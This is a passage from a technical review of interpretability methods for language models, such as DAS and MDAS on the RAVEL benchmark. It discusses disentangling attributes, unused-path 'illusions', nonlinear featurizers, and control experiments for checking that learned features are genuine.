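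One possible reason is that side effects depend more on how the model represents facts than on how those facts are logically related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's representations. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a proposal that an edit is more likely to disturb facts whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them, are similar to the edited fact's. This work is about changes to weights, but it could also explain why country and language are hard to separate in RAVEL. The model may represent them similarly because they usually appear together in its training text.

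### A procedure for diagnosis

When two attributes won't separate, an experimenter can check the likely explanations in this order:

1. **Check the wrong answers.** Source-city values point to a leak, and nonsense points to a damaged activation. Weight edits often produce nonsense too. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that GPT-2 got wrong after ROME edits, 42% of the answers were incorrect or unrelated text, 31% were evasive and 27% had not changed.
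2. **Measure how closely the attributes go together in the data.** For country and language, this could be the share of cities where people speak the country's most common language. The exceptions are the most useful test cases. If swapping the language feature from Montreal into Toronto changes "English" to "French", the feature must hold language information that doesn't come from the country, because both cities are in Canada.
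3. **Try other layers and tokens.** Include earlier tokens of the name and the last token of the prompt. Compare Isolation scores only where the Cause score is still high. Once the model has moved the information elsewhere, a swap changes nothing and Isolation looks excellent.
4. **Vary the size of the subspace.** Include larger ones if the target attribute rarely changes. For each size, plot how often the language changes against how often the country changes. If one size changes the country often and the language rarely, the attributes can be separated. If both rise together at every size, this method can't separate them.
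5. **Use a method with different assumptions.** DAS and MDAS both look for linear subspaces at a fixed token, so agreement between them adds little. A non-linear method, or one that chooses its own tokens, is a better check.

One success on new cities is more informative than several failures. If any method can change a city's country while preserving its language, and the feature it uses was already part of the model, then the earlier failures were due to the methods and not to how the model stores the attributes. If every method fails, it becomes more likely that the model stores the two attributes together, but a better method might still separate them.

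If the cause is still unclear, the experimenter can check whether the failed swaps follow a pattern. *Bucketing the Good Apples* demonstrates a systematic way to do this on a small GPT-2 model trained to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true. Swapping a feature that was supposed to hold the final answer gave the right result about 78% of the time. The researchers linked two inputs if swapping the feature between them worked in both directions, then looked for groups in which at least 98% of the possible pairs were linked.

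In the main group, "A and B" was always false, so the final answer depended only on C. The feature held the value of C, which was enough to give the right answer. In the other group, "A and B" was always true, so the answer was always "true" and even a swap that did nothing would have passed. The high success rate in that group was therefore uninformative, as it is for pairs of English-speaking cities when the target is language.

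For country and language, the experimenter could swap the country and compare how often the language also changes for cities where people speak the country's main language and for exceptions such as Montreal. If the language usually changes for the first kind of city but not for the exceptions, this would suggest that the model infers the language from the country by default and stores it separately only for the exceptions. If the language changes equally often for both kinds, shared directions or a poor feature would be more likely.

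## Checking that a trained feature was already in the model

DAS and MDAS adjust a subspace until swapping its values produces the right answers. Their loss doesn't depend on whether the model uses that subspace when nobody intervenes. Training could therefore create a new way to control the model's answer about the continent instead of finding the one the model already has, and the Cause and Isolation scores might look the same in both cases.

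RAVEL is supposed to show where the model stores a city's continent, and a control that training has created doesn't show that. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change an answer. The risk of creating a new control is greatest for methods that learn from the results of swaps, which are also the highest-ranked methods.

### How a swap can work through an unused path

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda describe one way this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They start from what a swap needs in order to work. The activations for the two prompts must differ along the chosen direction, or there is nothing to transfer. Changing the activation along that direction must also be able to change the answer. In a feature that the model really uses, the same direction has both properties. But a trained direction can also combine two unrelated ones:

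- A disconnected direction varies with the input, but no later part of the model reads it.
- A dormant direction would change the answer if its value changed, but its value is practically the same for every normal input.

Swapping along either of these alone does nothing. Swapping along a mixture of the two can change the answer.

The paper shows this with a tiny network that classifies cities as European or Asian. One MLP layer has two neurons. The first is negative for European cities and positive for Asian ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always zero. A third number carries the continent past this layer. Later layers add twice the second neuron's value to that number, and the model outputs "Asia" if the total is positive and "Europe" if it is negative.

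| Activation | First neuron (disconnected) | Second neuron (dormant) | Number carried past the layer | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | Europe |
| Tokyo | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Asia |
| Paris with Tokyo's first neuron | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | Europe |
| Paris with both of Tokyo's neurons | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | Europe |
| Paris swapped along the diagonal | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 | Asia |

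The diagonal direction weights the two neurons equally. The Paris activation (−4, 0) has a component of (−2, −2) along this direction, and removing it leaves (−2, 2). The Tokyo activation has a component of (2, 2) along the diagonal, and adding this to the remainder from Paris gives (0, 4). The cities differed only in the first neuron, but the swap has moved that difference into the second, where later layers read it. The total becomes −4 + 2 × 4 = 4, the same as for Tokyo.

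Gradient descent can easily find this direction because the effect of the swap increases steadily as the direction turns from the first neuron towards the second, peaking at 45 degrees. One warning sign in the table is that swapping both neurons completely has no effect, yet swapping only part of their combined activation changes the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained one DAS direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it, each to carry the order of the two names. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A value of 0% means no change, and anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the other name.

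| What the swap replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is easy to identify. The layer's last step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything afterwards. Most of the DAS direction's effect there depends on those dimensions. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the original answer. In the residual stream, every subspace can affect some later component, so the researchers tested what three attention heads known to copy the name can read. The residual-stream direction barely depends on its disconnected part.

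They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned. The effect also appeared with subspaces of 100 dimensions. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The same mechanism may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

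They advise running DAS in the residual stream, because every update at a token passes through it. RAVEL does this, but the protection is incomplete because RAVEL swaps at the city's name and the model answers at a later token. By layer 16 of Llama2-7B, attention may already have copied the continent from the name to later tokens, so some of the information can still bypass the swap.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

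In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom also developed DAS and RAVEL, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine feature will usually have a disconnected part too, because natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore. If they are right, losing much of the effect when this part is removed is not evidence against the feature being genuine.

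They demonstrate this with the third number in the tiny network, which both sides accept as the genuine carrier. When they remove its disconnected part and swap the rest, only 20% of the effect is left. In the cities example, the total would rise from −4 to −2.4, so the model would still answer "Europe".

This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than unit length, which the swap formula doesn't allow. Rescaling the vector restores the full effect, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that the loss would grow. The same procedure also restores the full effect of the diagonal direction. Because the network has only one output, later layers depend on only one direction, and every feature that affects the output passes the test. The example shows that the test is useless in a network this small, but not that it would reject a genuine feature in GPT-2.

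A better argument for the reply is that the labels depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the tiny network's three numbers makes the diagonal the genuine carrier. They answer that such a rotation in a real Transformer would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which researchers have good reason to treat as separate components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The direction in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Log-odds can shift without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name gains the difference, the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component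 that moves the preference halfway is important.

The original paper also reports unused paths for facts, such as a direction that makes GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The criticism is harder to answer here because the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction can succeed on one pair just by producing the source prompt's answer.

The two groups obtain similar results when they run the same experiment. In the reply, DAS reaches about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after the same layer and 4% in the MLP activations. The groups still disagree about whether a confirmed case would be an error or a discovery about latent structure in the model, and about how often such cases occur.

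### How readily training takes an unused path

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by adding paths to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These paths are inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushes the model's later layers out of their normal state. Switching the paths off shows which successful swaps depended on them.

One of the tasks was to choose "he" or "she" after a text such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models. In the three designs where individual neurons left their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted paths. In a fourth design, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the share was 6% to 25%.

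On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the share for the first three designs was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS seems to use whichever path is easier. The planted paths were deliberately made strong, so these figures show that this can happen in training but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary models.

Liu and Chen checked unmodified models indirectly. After a swap, they forced neurons in later layers back into the ranges they normally have when the model gives the new answer, and measured how much support for that answer disappeared. At most 0.8% of the successful swaps by standard methods relied heavily on values outside these ranges. This is reassuring, but the check caught no more than 2.6% of the successes that used the fourth kind of planted path, so it would miss natural paths of that kind. Nobody seems to have run it on RAVEL.

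### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activation, which limits what it can build. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that limit. If the featurizer can be any invertible function, then for any network and any proposed algorithm there is a featurizer that makes every swap give the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

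- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for a language model, though the third can fail in theory. They are enough, roughly, because the featurizer can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the featurizer can identify Paris and Tokyo individually and turn the result of the swap into any activation that makes the model answer "Asia". This works wherever the model stores the continent, and even if the model doesn't store it at all.

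The theorem proves only that such a featurizer exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for indirect object identification. With a nonlinear featurizer, swaps worked perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, rotations worked almost as well only after full training, when the model had learned the task.

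A flexible featurizer can also make it hard to tell where a variable is. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at the first two. The nonlinear featurizer did almost perfectly at all three, so its scores could not be used to locate the variable.

This supports Arad and colleagues' warning about the shared task's nonlinear extensions of DAS. The tanh version departs much less from a rotation than the networks Sutter and colleagues trained, so the concern is weaker there. HyperDAS swaps a linear subspace, but a network uses both prompts to choose that subspace, so the whole procedure is nonlinear. Its score could come from lookup, because its test cities were all familiar, but it kept most of that score with less access to the prompts, so lookup probably isn't the main explanation.

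RAVEL is also harder to satisfy than the tasks in these experiments. In many prompts, the question comes after the city's name, so the featurizer has no access to it. The same altered activation then has to produce "Asia" for one question and "French" for another. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such an activation exists.

### What new entities rule out

A lookup table fails on entities it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear featurizer no longer worked. RAVEL's Entity split also tests on entities that were not used in training.

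MDAS's Cause score for a laureate's award year is 27.4 on new templates but only 4.0 on new laureates, so training probably fitted the subspace to particular people. The subspace may hold whatever distinguishes the laureates in the training set, so that swapping it makes the model treat one of them as another and give that person's year. To work on new laureates, it would have to hold something that winners from the same year have in common.

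The model could still have a general representation of the year despite the low score. The Entity split leaves about 300 laureates for training, spread over more than 100 award years. That is fewer than three per year on average, which may be too few for MDAS to find the representation. Measuring how far the wrong answers are from the right year would help. If most were only a few years off, the feature would hold the approximate date.

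Testing on new entities can expose memorisation, but a user needs other controls to detect an unused path, because such a path can work for every entity. In the cities example, the diagonal direction works for any European city and any Asian one, including pairs not used in training. When Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in the MLP layer on new names, places, objects and sentence templates, it kept its effect.

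### Controls to run

| Control | Warning sign | Published for RAVEL? |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new entities | The score is much lower than for familiar entities | Yes, the Entity split |
| Train on a model with random weights | Swaps succeed although the model has learned nothing | None found |
| Shuffle the labels | The method learns false values for familiar entities | None found |
| Limit the size of the subspace | Only very large subspaces work | Partly, as a choice of settings |
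| Compare with natural activations | The answer depends on values that never occur on normal prompts | None found |

A model with random weights fails every RAVEL prompt, so the experimenter has to take the entities, prompts and labels from the trained model's version of the dataset. Only the Cause score is informative, because the random model has no correct answers to preserve. Even a sound method may score above zero on the random model. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies with linear methods sometimes got above-chance results on random models, so the useful figure is the difference between the trained and random models' Cause scores.

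**Shuffled labels.** The experimenter assigns each laureate a fixed, false award year and trains MDAS to make the model produce it. The test has to use laureates from the training set in new templates, since no method could guess an invented year for a new person. If the Cause score came close to 27.4, memorisation could explain all of the original result. Researchers first used controls like this for classifiers. Sutter and colleagues report that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied one to interventions in CausalGym (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks.

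**Subspace size.** A subspace of 2,048 dimensions in Llama2-7B has about 8.4 million trainable numbers, 16 times as many as one of 128 dimensions, so it has more room to memorise. Huang and colleagues tried several sizes to find the best score, but did not look for the smallest that worked. A feature that works on new entities with only a few dimensions is better evidence that it was already in the model than one that needs half the activation. But even a small subspace can use an unused path, since a single direction was enough for the one in GPT-2.

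**Natural activations.** Liu and Chen found that measuring how far the altered activation lies from those the model produces on real prompts can be misleading. On the pronoun task, the swaps that worked through planted paths tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Checking the effect on later layers works better. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* had already distinguished harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from those that activate an unused path.

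Forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges is a fairly good way to distinguish successes that needed a planted path from those that didn't. When the path pushed individual neurons out of range, this check correctly ranked pairs containing one success of each kind 82% to 100% of the time. When the path kept every neuron in range, the check was much less reliable in the three larger models.

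An experimenter can also discourage unused paths during training. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for activity in later layers that differs from what normally accompanies the new answer. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied on the three more visible kinds of planted path from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the overall success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred DAS from the directions that carry the model's own signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used those planted paths.
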